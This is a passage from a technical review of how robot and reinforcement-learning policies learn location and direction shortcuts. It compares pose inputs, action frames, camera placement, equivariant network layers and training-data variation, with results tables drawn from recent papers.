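Pose input doesn't always reduce success this much. When Cui and colleagues raised and lowered the table by 1 to 10 cm in simulation, π0 still succeeded in 86.4% of episodes on average. However, none of the eight models they tested stayed above 80% at every shift up to 10 cm. The training data may explain the difference. LIBERO's demonstrations cover many tasks, whereas Zhao and colleagues taught π0 a single task at a single height, so the pose reading predicted the correct movement almost perfectly.

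Removing the pose input also helped a shirt-folding policy transfer to a different robot. The first robot measured positions from the table and the second from its own body, so the same coordinates referred to different places. After 5,000 steps of further training, the policy without pose input succeeded in 70.0% of trials and the policy with it in 33.3%.

### Choosing the output frame

Removing the pose from the input helped only when the output was also relative to the gripper. The table compares four kinds of output. Zhao and colleagues tested them without pose input, using the pen task and wide-view cameras. Feng and colleagues trained more than 500 models and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots. Their figures are average task-progress scores and include some simulated tasks. One column is for networks that predict the movement directly, and the other for flow matching, which starts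 from random noise and refines it into a movement.

| Output | Feng: direct prediction | Feng: flow matching | Zhao: training positions | Zhao: new heights | Zhao: holder moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gripper pose | 63.4 | 71.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gripper displacement | 78.4 | 82.9 | 100% | 98.4% | 58.4% |
| Absolute joint angles | 71.2 | 79.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint changes | 79.7 | 88.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

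Both studies favour relative outputs, but they appear to disagree about joints. Feng and colleagues got their best results with joint changes, whereas in the other study's pen task, joint changes failed completely once anything moved. The results differ because Feng and colleagues placed objects evenly across a 6 by 6 grid of the workspace in both training and testing, so their policies never had to handle an unfamiliar position. A designer relying on such a test would choose joint changes, and the robot could then fail on a higher table. Even in Feng and colleagues' study, gripper outputs did relatively better, and were sometimes best, when a policy had to work on two kinds of robot or started from a pretrained model.

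A policy with absolute outputs can learn a location shortcut even without pose input. If the pen holder never moves during training, the correct final target is always the same set of numbers, and the network can learn to output them whatever the camera shows.

Absolute targets have an advantage when the robot executes commands inaccurately. Cui and colleagues simulated a calibration fault by rotating every commanded movement by 2 to 25 degrees. X-VLA, which outputs absolute poses, succeeded in 96.8% of episodes with the fault and 97.6% without it. The other seven models they tested on all four LIBERO suites fell to between 46% and 78%. Cui and colleagues suggest that an absolute target lets the arm keep closing the remaining distance, while errors in displacements add up. But when the table height changed, X-VLA had the lowest success rate of the eight, at 55.5%. The models also differ in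 their training data, so the output frame may not fully explain these results.

### Room-fixed and wrist-mounted cameras

Without pose input, the policy relies entirely on camera images. Zhao and colleagues therefore put wide-view cameras above and below the gripper, each covering about 120 by 120 degrees, compared with 87 by 58 degrees for the normal camera. They then removed or cropped views in the pen task to see which views mattered.

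| Wrist cameras | Overhead camera | Success at new heights | Success with the holder moved 5 or 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 21.7% | 13.3% |
| One, normal view | yes | 86.7% | 26.7% |
| Two, normal view | yes | 92.0% | 40.0% |
| One, wide view | yes | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Two, wide view | yes | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| Two, wide view | no | 100% | 100% |

(The paper is inconsistent about the single normal camera: the trial counts given earlier, 30 and 17 out of 30, average 78%, not 86.7%.)

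A wider view helped most when the holder moved sideways, probably because the holder was often outside a narrow camera's view. *Rethinking Camera Choice* (2026) found the same dependence on field of view in simulation. Without pose input, policies with an ordinary wrist camera lost most of their performance, while policies with a fisheye camera still performed well. The fisheye image apparently shows enough of the surroundings for the policy to locate the gripper relative to them.

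Removing the overhead camera helped even more. In harder tests, it raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when the table was at 100 cm, and from 0% to 80% when the holder was 20 cm from its training position. When the holder was twice its original height, the success rate rose from 46.7% to 86.7%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the change in the camera images. When the table rises, the overhead camera produces images unlike any in training, whereas the wrist cameras can produce almost the same view as before once the gripper has moved with the table. A location shortcut would have the same effect, since a fixed camera shows the gripper's position in the room almost as clearly as a pose reading does. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but the remedy is the same for both.

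Other evidence suggests that policies can infer location from the camera image. OpenVLA-OFT ignored a corrupted pose reading in Cui and colleagues' test, yet a model of the same type returned to the target's old position in all of Zhang and colleagues' swap episodes. Removing that model's pose input would therefore probably not have cured the shortcut. Fixed cameras also have to stay where they were during training. Moving the scene camera by 20 degrees around the workspace, and somewhat nearer or farther away, cut average success across Cui and colleagues' eight models from 93.2% to 44.8%, a larger drop than any other change of similar severity caused.

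Relying on wrist cameras has drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues report that moving the robot and table to a new background may require more training. On two-armed robots, an unfamiliar view from the idle arm's camera sometimes made that arm move unexpectedly. A robot may also need the overhead camera's wider view to find something across the room.

### Pose measured from the start of the episode

Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues tested the middle option between an absolute pose and no pose in *When Absolute State Fails* (2026). They all work at Telexistence, which makes robots for shops. Their robot's arm is mounted on a carriage that slides along a horizontal and a vertical rail behind a convenience-store shelf. The robot has to pick up a fallen bottle and stand it upright.

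Let s_t be the carriage's position on the rails at time t, s₀ its position at the start of the episode, and a_t the target position that the policy should output. The researchers compared three encodings:

- Absolute: the policy receives s_t and outputs a_t.
- Relative to the start: it receives s_t − s₀ and outputs a_t − s₀.
- No rail reading: it receives nothing about the rails and outputs each target minus the position at the start of the chunk.

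If the carriage started at 120 cm, is now at 125 cm and should go to 128 cm, the absolute policy receives 125 and outputs 128. The second policy receives 5 and outputs 8, and the third outputs 3. Only the two rail coordinates differed between the encodings. For the arm's other joints, all three policies received absolute angles and output absolute targets.

The policies learned from 2,500 demonstrations totalling about 70 hours. Each test episode was scored out of four, with one point each for grasping the bottle, turning it upright, setting its base on the shelf, and letting go without it falling over.

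| | Absolute | Relative to the start | No rail reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, rail positions in the training range | 0.75 | 3.30 | 2.25 |
| Mean score, new rail positions and bottle types | 0.00 | 2.94 | 2.56 |
| Full success, in the training range | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| Full success, new positions and bottle types | 0% | 25% | 20% |

The absolute policy scored zero partly because it moved so dangerously at new positions that the researchers stopped the test and counted it as a failure.

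The other two columns come from only 36 episodes per policy. The mean scores are consistent with 20 of these being in the training range and 16 outside it. The success rates of 50% and 20% in the training range would then mean 10 and 4 bottles out of 20. If the two encodings were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur in about one comparison in ten. The difference is clearer in the mean scores, which also count partial success. Outside the training range, 25% and 20% differ by about one bottle, so the study doesn't show which encoding works better there.

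Measuring the carriage's position from its starting position removes its location in the shop but keeps how far it has moved, which can help the policy judge what stage of the task it has reached. This works only if the starting position varies along with the target. In the training data, the carriage hardly moved along the horizontal rail during an episode, so it must have started almost level with the bottle each time. The starting position therefore contained most of the information about where the bottle was.

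If every episode starts from the same pose, subtracting that pose only subtracts a constant, as with the landmark anchor in Tag. Suppose the arm in the pen task always starts 100 cm above the floor. A policy that has learned to go down 20 cm to reach an 80 cm table would hit a 90 cm table, which is only 10 cm below the start. Separately, *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) raises the possibility that a robot's starting pose acts as a shortcut for selecting what kind of action to take.

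### Whether the two studies conflict

Zhao and colleagues recommend removing the pose, while Alvarez and colleagues got their best results by keeping it in relative form. The two results are compatible because both studies found that absolute readings fail at new positions, and Zhao and colleagues did not test a pose measured from the start of the episode.

"No pose" also means different things in the two studies. Zhao and colleagues removed every reading of the robot's body and used gripper displacements, while Alvarez and colleagues removed two of ten readings and kept absolute targets for the arm's joints. They also changed the input and output together, so the relative encoding's advantage may come partly from its output. Targets measured from the start of the episode stay consistent across chunks, whereas targets measured from the start of each chunk can drift, as they observed.

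Alvarez and colleagues used one wrist camera and two cameras on the carriage, so all three moved along the rails with the robot. They considered this view sufficient for the task and added no wide-view cameras. A policy that loses sight of the bottle's base while pressing the bottle against the shelf could still benefit from knowing how far the carriage has moved. In the pen task, the cameras showed everything that mattered, so a pose reading could add little.

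The relative pose is worth trying first when a robot starts each task in a useful place relative to the target, as mobile robots often do. For an arm on a fixed base that always starts from the same posture, removing the pose is the better first choice, as long as the wrist cameras can see the target throughout.

### When pose input helps or harms vision

Pose readings improved success rates only slightly in two 2026 papers. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared otherwise identical versions of π0.5 on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Without pose input, the policy succeeded in 54.6% of episodes. Five versions received the readings at different points in the network and succeeded in 55.7% to 57.7% of episodes, but only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. *Qwen-VLA* reports gains of at most 1.3 percentage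 points from joint angles.

The benefit was larger on longer tasks. Over 20 tasks with two or three stages, success rose from 28.4% without pose input to 39.0% with the last eight readings, probably because recent movement shows which stage the robot has reached. Gripper poses and joint angles worked about equally well as input. These tests used new episodes of familiar tasks, so they measure the benefit of pose input under training conditions, not any drop in success when the layout changes.

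Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* that adding the gripper's pose to camera input lowered success even under training conditions, from 72.6% of episodes to 62.8%, averaged over eight simulated tasks. In these tasks the target's position varied from episode to episode, so the gripper's pose could not reveal it. In the pen task, the holder never moved during training, which may be why pose input did no harm there until the test changed.

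To find out when the harm occurs, Lu and colleagues let a camera-only policy assemble two parts and handed control to the policy with pose input for ten steps at a time. The switch had little effect while the arm continued a steady movement. It noticeably lowered success when the movement was about to change and the policy depended most on camera images, for example when the arm had to locate the base before fitting the part onto it.

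Lu and colleagues attribute this to how the network trains. During most of a demonstration, the arm keeps doing what it was doing, so its next movement is easier to predict from a few pose numbers than from an image. The network quickly reduces its error by using the pose, and little error remains to train its image-processing layers.

Their remedy slows the learning of the layers that process the pose, mostly around changes of movement. A separate network estimates the probability ρ that the current step belongs to such a change. If ω stands for the weights of the pose layers, η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient of the error, the update becomes

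ω′ = ω − λ(1 − ρ) η∇L.

With the paper's setting of λ = 0.3, these layers learn at 30% of the normal rate when ρ is 0 and at 3% when ρ is 0.9. The change applies only during the first half of training. It raised average success on the eight tasks to 80.7%, above that of the camera-only policies. On four tasks with objects outside their training positions, average success was 58% with cameras alone, 43% with cameras and pose, and 69% with cameras, pose and this change. Pose input can therefore be useful even when objects move, if the network also learns to use its cameras.

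The "push-wall" task shows why a policy can need the pose. The arm pushes a cylinder to a fixed point behind a wall, out of the camera's view. Camera-only policies succeeded in 63.2% of episodes, while policies that received the pose but had it hidden at random during training succeeded in 79.2%. Absolute position helps here for the same reason it helps with the hidden pit in the corridor.

### An action frame that the network learns

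All the frames so far come from a rule that the designer wrote down. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, let the network choose the axes for its own output. Five of the ten authors work at One Robotics. Their method, MCF-Proto, replaces only the last part of a vision-language-action model. At each step it predicts a rotation R_t from the images and instruction, along with a movement in the rotated frame, and then turns the movement back into world axes:

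Δx_t = R_t Δx_t^local, Δr_t = R_t Δr_t^local.

Here Δx is the gripper's displacement and Δr its rotation. Suppose the robot pulls open a drawer by 3 cm. The world-frame displacement is (3, 0, 0) if the drawer opens along the x-axis and (0, 3, 0) if it opens along the y-axis. With a suitable rotation for each case, the local displacement is always (3, 0, 0), so the network can reuse what it has learned about pulling.

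The network produces each local movement by blending 16 learned patterns for displacement and 16 for rotation, using the same patterns for every task. Training compares only the final world-frame movement with the demonstration, so nobody has to label the correct axes. It also penalizes abrupt turns of the frame between steps.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus. The table compares it with OpenVLA-OFT and, in each column, with the best of the eight earlier models.

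| Model | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Object layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| Best earlier model under each change | – | 66.4% | 50.3% | 77.1% |
| MCF-Proto | 97.7% | 69.7% | 66.0% | 82.1% |

The gain is largest when the arm starts in another pose. How much of it comes from the frame is less clear, because MCF-Proto uses a newer vision-language model than OpenVLA-OFT, and the comparison under changed conditions does not include that newer model with an ordinary output. Yang and colleagues did make this comparison on standard LIBERO, where the ordinary output scored 93.8%, the learned frame alone 94.7%, the shared patterns alone 94.4%, and the two together 96.9%. Adding the two training penalties raised the score to 97.7%. The frame therefore did little by itself and helped mainly by making the patterns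 easier to share.

A learned frame also lacks the guarantee that subtraction provides. The network computes R_t from its whole input, including pictures from fixed cameras and the robot's pose, so the rotation can depend on where the gripper is in the room. The network can also still produce any world-frame movement by choosing a local movement to match the rotation it has predicted. MCF-Proto can therefore make it easier to learn a rule that applies in many directions, but it doesn't rule out a location shortcut.

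## Networks with built-in symmetry

Restricting a network's weights can make it equivariant by construction, which means that if the scene turns, the movement the network outputs turns too, whatever it has learned. A frame that the network learns for itself does not guarantee this.

Some of the strongest recent robot policies combine symmetric layers with an agent-centred frame. Wang, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant diffusion policy for sample-efficient robotic manipulation*, trained policies on 12 simulated arm tasks with 100 demonstrations each. Their policy outputs positions relative to the gripper, and its layers are equivariant to rotations about the vertical axis. It succeeded in 76.5% of episodes on average, compared with 59.0% without the gripper-centred output and 37.2% without the symmetric layers.

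### Three ways to get the same symmetry

On the 7 by 7 grid, when the scene rotates, the correct action rotates with it. A designer can give a policy this property by converting its input, constraining its layers or training it on rotated copies of scenes.

Converting the input to a heading-aligned frame works with any network, but only if the agent has a heading. A grid agent that can move in all four directions may not have one. In that case, subtracting the agent's position can still remove the effect of shifts on the input, but not the effect of turns.

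Constraining the layers doesn't require knowing the agent's heading. The designer specifies how a rotation rearranges the inputs and outputs, and allows only weights for which rearranging the inputs rearranges the outputs in the specified way.

Training on rotated copies of the data does not change the network's architecture. The designer rotates each scene and its action together, so "goal on the right, move right" also gives "goal above, move up". The network has to learn the symmetry as well as the task. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* notes that this often takes more training and a larger network, and that the resulting symmetry is only approximate.

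| | Convert the input | Constrain the layers | Train on turned copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Exact, if the anchor's measured position and heading are exact | Exact for the chosen turns, even before training | None |
| What the designer supplies | The anchor's position and heading | How a turn changes every input and output | How a turn changes each scene and its action |
| Main cost | An error in the anchor affects the whole input | Specialised layers and more computation | Longer training, sometimes a larger network |

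Frame averaging makes an ordinary network symmetric without changing its layers. For quarter-turns, the program turns the input four ways, runs the network on each version, turns the four outputs back and averages them. If Φ is the ordinary network and G the set of turns, the result is

Ψ(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g Φ(g⁻¹x).

Suppose Φ always outputs "right". Turning its four outputs back gives one vote each for right, up, left and down, so Ψ chooses each action with probability 1/4. Averaging removes the preference for one direction but doesn't teach the policy where to go, so the designer has to train the network with the averaging in place.

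Many methods combine these approaches. According to *Phase-Conditioned Affordance Fields for SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Policies* (2026), *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* (2025) handles shifts by converting positions to the gripper's frame and handles rotations through its network layers. *EquiBim* (2026), a method for two-armed robots, instead imposes left–right symmetry on the policy's predictions during training, so it works with many kinds of network.

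### A layer for quarter-turns

Suppose the input is the recentred 13 by 13 picture of the grid, with a 1 in the goal's cell and 0 everywhere else. A single layer computes a score for each action by multiplying every cell by a weight and adding the results. With 169 cells and four actions, it has 676 weights, which form a matrix W. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) gives the general method for making such a layer symmetric.

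1. Describe what the turn does to the input. A quarter-turn anticlockwise moves the goal from displacement (a, b) to (−b, a). Let L be the matrix that rearranges the 169 cells in this way.

2. Describe what it does to the output. "Right" becomes "up", "up" becomes "left", "left" becomes "down" and "down" becomes "right". With the actions in the order up, right, down, left, the matrix K changes (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) into (p₂, p₃, p₄, p₁).

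3. Require the same result whether the turn comes before or after the layer. This means K W x = W L x for every input x, and therefore K W = W L.

4. Solve for the weights. The 169 weights for "up" can take any values, but the weights for the other actions have to be turned copies of them. The layer now has 169 free weights instead of 676.

Let w(a, b) be the score for "up" when the goal is at displacement (a, b). The score for "right" is then w(−b, a), for "down" w(−a, −b), and for "left" w(b, −a). Suppose training produces w(2, 1) = 1, w(−1, 2) = 2, w(−2, −1) = −1 and w(1, −2) = −2. The table shows the scores when the goal is two cells right and one up, and again after a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

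| Action | Score, goal at (2, 1) | Probability | Score, goal at (−1, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Right | 2 | 0.70 | −1 | 0.03 |
| Down | −1 | 0.03 | −2 | 0.01 |
| Left | −2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.26 |

The turn has only permuted the probabilities. The 0.70 for "right" has moved to "up", and the 0.26 for "up" has moved to "left". Any change to these four weights affects all four turned versions of the scene, so the network does not have to learn each version separately.

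Solving the constraint by hand is laborious for larger networks, so van der Pol and colleagues do it numerically. They take any matrix W and compute

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ_g K_g⁻¹ W L_g.

The operator S turns the input, applies the weights, turns the output back, and averages over all the turns. The result always satisfies the symmetry constraint, and weights that already satisfy it do not change. Applying S to random matrices gives a set of basis matrices that satisfy the constraint, and training adjusts only how much of each the layer uses.

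The same averaging removes a fixed preference for one direction. Suppose a layer adds the constants (0, 4, 0, 0) to the scores, which favours "right" whatever the input. Averaging over the four turns gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which raises all four scores equally.

A deeper network keeps its hidden features in sets of four, one for each direction, and rotating the input by a quarter-turn reorders the features within each set. An activation function applied to each number separately preserves this behaviour, so a stack of such layers is also equivariant. Similarly, an image network uses each filter together with three rotated copies.

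### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

A diffusion policy starts with a random sequence of movements and removes the noise step by step. Wang, Hart and colleagues first built rotational symmetry into this process in *Equivariant Diffusion Policy* (2024). Their 2026 version adds shift symmetry and takes a point cloud as input instead of a grid of small cubes called voxels. The table shows average success on 12 tasks from MimicGen, a benchmark that generates many demonstrations from a few human ones.

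| Policy | 100 demonstrations | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy, camera images | 42.0% | 57.8% | 71.4% |
| Symmetric, voxels (2024) | 63.9% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| Symmetric, point cloud (2026) | 76.5% | 81.6% | 82.3% |

With 100 demonstrations, the newest policy outperforms the ordinary one trained on 1,000. Its lead shrinks from 34.5 percentage points to 10.9 with more demonstrations, so symmetry mainly reduces the number needed. The policies also receive different inputs, with voxels and point clouds built from four cameras and the ordinary policy's images taken from two. The drop to 37.2% without symmetric layers is better evidence that the layers help, because the input was a point cloud in both cases. All these scores are the best of 50 evaluations during training, so they are somewhat inflated.

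Wang, Hart and colleagues compared symmetric and ordinary networks on a real robot arm, giving both voxels as input. After 20 to 60 demonstrations per task, the symmetric policy succeeded in 80% to 95% of trials across six tasks, and the ordinary one in 0% to 60%. One task was baking a bagel, with the oven in three poses during training. The symmetric policy also succeeded in seven of eight new oven poses. In the other, it opened the oven and pulled out the tray, but the arm's joint limits prevented it from picking up the bagel.

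Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy*, measured the contribution of simpler changes. They used the same 12 tasks, 100 demonstrations and a wide-view wrist camera.

| Outputs and image network | Average success |
|---|---|
| Absolute targets, ordinary network | 40.8% |
| Targets relative to the gripper, ordinary network | 46.7% |
| Relative targets, symmetric network | 55.8% |
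| Relative targets, pretrained ordinary network | 57.3% |
| Relative targets, pretrained network with frame averaging | 61.4% |

Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that a policy with a wrist camera and relative targets is already equivariant to every shift and turn of the whole scene. If T is the gripper's pose and A is the relative target, the absolute target is TA. Moving everything, including the gripper, by g changes T to gT but leaves the wrist image unchanged. The network therefore outputs the same A, and the new target is gTA, which is the old target moved by g. The proof assumes that the network does not receive the gripper's pose as input. They kept the pose as an input because it is informative, so their policies are only approximately equivariant.

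The symmetric image network still added 9.1 percentage points, which Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute to better recognition of local patterns. The gripper's frame covers cases where the gripper and the object turn together. Symmetric layers also relate views of a mug before and after it turns in front of a still gripper.

Pretraining on ordinary photographs helped about as much as the symmetric layers did. Adding frame averaging to the pretrained network gained another 4.1 points on average, with six tasks improving, four getting slightly worse and two staying the same. The version with frame averaging took about twice as long to train as the original diffusion policy, but about half as long as the 2024 symmetric policy with image input. *Efficient Hybrid SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Flow Policy via Spherical Harmonics for Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out that diffusion can also be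 slow during use, because it can need hundreds of denoising steps, each of which runs an already complex symmetric network. The paper uses flow matching instead.

Training on transformed copies of the data can be competitive with using symmetric layers. *Pix2Act* (2026), which uses such copies, averaged 75.2% on ten MimicGen tasks, compared with 63.1% for the 2024 voxel policy. It also represents actions as positions in the image, so the copies may explain only part of the gain. The comparison does not include the 2026 point-cloud policy. The two approaches can also be combined, as Wang, Hart and colleagues did by adding rotated training copies to their symmetric policies.

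The benefit of built-in symmetry depends on how much the test varies object positions. Wang, Hart and colleagues found that tasks with randomly placed objects generally gained most. *EfficientFlow* (2025) reports a smaller gain on Robomimic, a benchmark whose starting positions vary little. Its symmetric policy averaged 62.9%, compared with 56.3% for an ordinary diffusion policy, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the four tasks.

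### Earlier results in reinforcement learning

Van der Pol and colleagues tested their layers on three small problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and mirroring the scene swaps "left" and "right". In Pong, flipping the picture swaps "up" and "down". In the third problem, the agent chased moving prey on a 7 by 7 grid whose opposite edges join, which makes the symmetry exact. The agent received a picture centred on itself, and its layers were symmetric under quarter-turns. In all three, the symmetric networks learned faster than ordinary ones of similar size, over 15 to 25 training runs per problem. On the Atari game Breakout, the difference was much smaller.

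In Pong, they also tried two alternatives. One flipped training pictures at random. The other gave an ordinary network both the picture and its mirror image, flipped the second output back and averaged the two outputs. That average is also exactly symmetric, but the network with symmetric layers learned faster, so its advantage probably comes from sharing weights inside the network and not just from a symmetric output. The Pong results cover only the first 15 million frames of training, while a typical run lasts 50 to 200 million, so they show faster early learning but not whether the final policy is better.

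*SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied symmetric networks to simulated robot arms. The input was a depth image centred on the gripper, with axes fixed to the robot's base. The policy is equivariant, meaning that when the image rotates, the gripper's horizontal movement rotates with it, while its vertical movement, change of orientation and opening stay the same. The critic, which estimates the value of an action, is invariant when the image and action rotate together.

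An invariant critic can easily become too symmetric. Suppose the image and the action each produce a list of four numbers, one per direction, and both point right, so each list is (0, 1, 0, 0). The eight numbers add up to 2, but they would also add up to 2 if the action pointed left, so a critic that only adds cannot distinguish a good direction from a bad one. The paper avoids this by taking a maximum. If the critic first adds the two lists entry by entry, the maximum is 2 when the directions match and 1 when they do not.

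In the paper's tests with a continuous range of movements, only the symmetric agent learned to pick up objects and open drawers. On four harder tasks, it also outperformed agents that trained on rotated copies of both images and actions. *SymVD* (2026) warns that symmetry constraints narrow exploration and can make it hard for learning to converge without expert guidance. Every agent in these experiments began with some expert demonstrations, so the results do not rule out that problem.

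### The direction shortcut as a test

If the goal never leaves the top-right corner of the 7 by 7 grid, a policy with recentred input can still learn "go up and right". Adding quarter-turn symmetry to the network prevents this, because a network that moves right when the goal is three cells to the right must also move left when the goal is three cells to the left.

The 168 possible displacements form 42 sets of four rotated versions. The 48 displacements in the corner task include at least one from every set, so learning the correct action for all 48 determines a correct action for the other 120. The policy then solves all 2,352 placements, compared with 735 for the policy "go up and right".

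Charniak tested almost exactly this on the grid with 5 by 5 free cells. Charniak recentred the picture on the agent, used one triangular set of weights for a quarter of it, and turned the picture four times to cover the rest. A further step shared weights between mirror images. The table shows the share of test games completed, alongside the results for the other two inputs.

| Training layouts | World frame | Agent-centred | Agent-centred with turn and mirror symmetry |
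|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 89% |
| 2 | 20% | 62% | 91% |
| 4 | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 8 | 24% | 93% | 100% |
| 16 | 28% | 90% | 100% |

The gain is largest with one training layout, when most directions are missing from the data. With 16 layouts, the agent-centred policy already completes most games, but symmetry shortens its routes, reducing the average number of unnecessary moves from 2.29 to 0.14. Charniak did not test the symmetric weights without recentring, so the table does not show their effect alone.

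Charniak argues that the shift symmetry of ordinary convolution would not have had the same effect, because it does not suit the fixed grid, whose outer walls appear only at the edges.

*SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test with robot arms. A symmetric agent and ordinary ones trained with objects in one fixed orientation, such as a drawer that always faced the same way, and were then tested on random orientations. Only the symmetric agent succeeded. None of the agents trained on rotated copies of the data, so the test does not show whether such copies would have let the ordinary agents succeed.

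The guarantee disappears if any later layer is unconstrained. In van der Pol and colleagues' experiments, agents learned Pong fastest with symmetric image layers followed by ordinary ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues combine symmetric image layers with an ordinary denoising network. These designs can help a policy learn, but the ordinary layers can still bias it towards a fixed direction.

A fully symmetric network can still learn any shortcut that turns with the scene. For example, if the picture shows the agent's heading, and during training the agent always faced up with the goal above and to its right, the network can learn to move ahead and to the agent's right. This rule satisfies the symmetry constraint and works in training, but it fails when the goal is behind the agent. Similarly, a CoinRun network with left–right symmetry could not prefer "right" in every picture, but it could still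 head for the end wall, because mirroring the level moves the wall too. Symmetry also does not determine whether a policy follows a target's colour or its shape.

A network whose only built-in symmetry is rotation can still learn a location shortcut. In a world-frame picture of a square room, a quarter-turn moves the corners along with the goal, so the rule "go to the corner nearest the goal" is consistent with the symmetry. This rule earns full reward while the goal is in a corner, but if the goal moves to (5, 6), it still sends the agent to (7, 7). Centring the picture on the agent and leaving out the walls removes the information about where the corners are.

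### When the scene breaks the symmetry

Real robot tasks rarely satisfy the symmetry condition exactly. Gravity and limited reach can break it, and so can the camera. When the objects on a table rotate, the new image from a side-view camera is not a rotated copy of the old one, and the robot's own arm may be in view without turning with the objects.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) distinguishes cases where this matters from cases where it may not. Let f be the correct function, x an input that can occur, and g a rotation that the network treats as a symmetry.

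- Correct equivariance: gx can also occur, and f(gx) = g f(x).
- Incorrect equivariance: gx can also occur, but f(gx) ≠ g f(x).
- Extrinsic equivariance: gx never occurs.

Incorrect equivariance always harms learning, because the network cannot give the right answer for both an input and its transformed version. Extrinsic equivariance can help, because it only restricts the network's output on inputs that never occur. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) applies the definitions to individual inputs, since one network can have all three types in different parts of a task.

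A tilted camera mostly produces the extrinsic case. Rotating its image gives a view the real camera would never record, with the table at an odd angle. The 2024 symmetric policy with image input faced this mismatch and still averaged 53.7%, compared with 42.0% for the ordinary policy. Wang, Hart and colleagues suggest that rotated images resemble real ones closely enough to help the network. Voxels and point clouds avoid most of the mismatch because they rotate with the scene, although the visible arm and camera noise still affect them.

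The corner task shows why the extrinsic case can be useful. Rotating any training displacement by 180 degrees gives a displacement that never occurs in training, so the constraint cannot conflict with the training data. When the goal later moves to the agent's left, the constraint supplies the correct action.

Wang, Hart and colleagues give "push the object to the left" as an example of incorrect equivariance. If nothing in the picture marks which way is left, an equivariant network turns its action when the picture is turned, although the task still requires the original direction. The symmetry that prevents the network from learning a fixed direction as a shortcut also prevents it from learning one when the task requires it. The designer can restore the symmetry by adding to the input an arrow that points in the required direction and turns with the scene.

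Because gravity makes the vertical direction special, designers usually build in symmetry only under rotations about the vertical axis. *Canonical Policy* (2025) compared this choice with symmetry under all three-dimensional rotations. Over 12 tasks, the vertical-axis version averaged 58.3% and the full version 56.0%. The gap is small, but it gives no reason to build in more symmetry than the task has.

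Small violations of symmetry need not make a policy fail. In *Morphological Symmetries of Deformable Objects* (2026), a two-armed robot learned to fold a T-shirt after 12 demonstrations, using frame averaging to build in mirror symmetry. It succeeded in all ten trials in the original scene and all ten in the mirrored scene. Its average error was higher in the mirrored scene, at 6.3 mm compared with 2.6 mm, and the paper attributes the increase to a setup that was only approximately symmetric.

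For larger violations of the symmetry, a designer can relax the constraint by using approximately equivariant networks, which allow some departure from symmetry everywhere. Chang and colleagues argue that these networks lose some data efficiency and can still become unstable when much of the task breaks the symmetry. They instead train a symmetric network and an ordinary one, with a gate λ that selects between them for each state and action.

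The gate λ depends on two more networks, one symmetric and one ordinary, trained to predict what happens next. Where the symmetry holds, the two predictions should agree. Near an obstacle that the input leaves out, the symmetric predictor can only average over the rotated versions of the scene, while the ordinary predictor can learn that the move is blocked. An unusually large disagreement sets λ to 1, which selects the ordinary network. Otherwise λ is 0.

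If δ is the error from assuming the symmetry in one update, the bound on the error in the optimal values becomes

max |(1 − λ)δ| / (1 − γ),

where the maximum runs over all states and actions. The bound is zero if the gate selects the ordinary network wherever the symmetry fails. In grid, walking and arm tasks, the gated agents outperformed both strictly and approximately symmetric ones. But the ordinary network has no protection against a direction shortcut, so a designer should test the policy with targets in new directions wherever the gate selects that network.

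## Varying positions in the training data

If the observation frame and the network's symmetry still allow a location shortcut, the training data must include cases where it fails. Adding levels or demonstrations does this only if the target's position varies across them, independently of anything else that could predict it.

### Thousands of levels with the coin in one place

Early experiments on generalization in games varied the number of levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million steps, and tested them all on new levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels overfitted substantially, doing much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. A gap remained even at 16,000 levels. The ninth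 agent, which saw about two million levels once each, did best.

The Procgen study of 2019 extended the experiment to 16 games and to sets of up to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

Both studies measured how far agents had memorized their levels. Neither could reveal a direction shortcut in CoinRun, because the coin never moved. The agent that later ran past a relocated coin had trained on 100,000 levels.

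Whether a policy learns a shortcut depends on how many training levels make the shortcut lose reward. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of those levels was enough to change the agent's behaviour considerably.

### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy may still pursue a proxy goal after ordinary training if levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are too rare.

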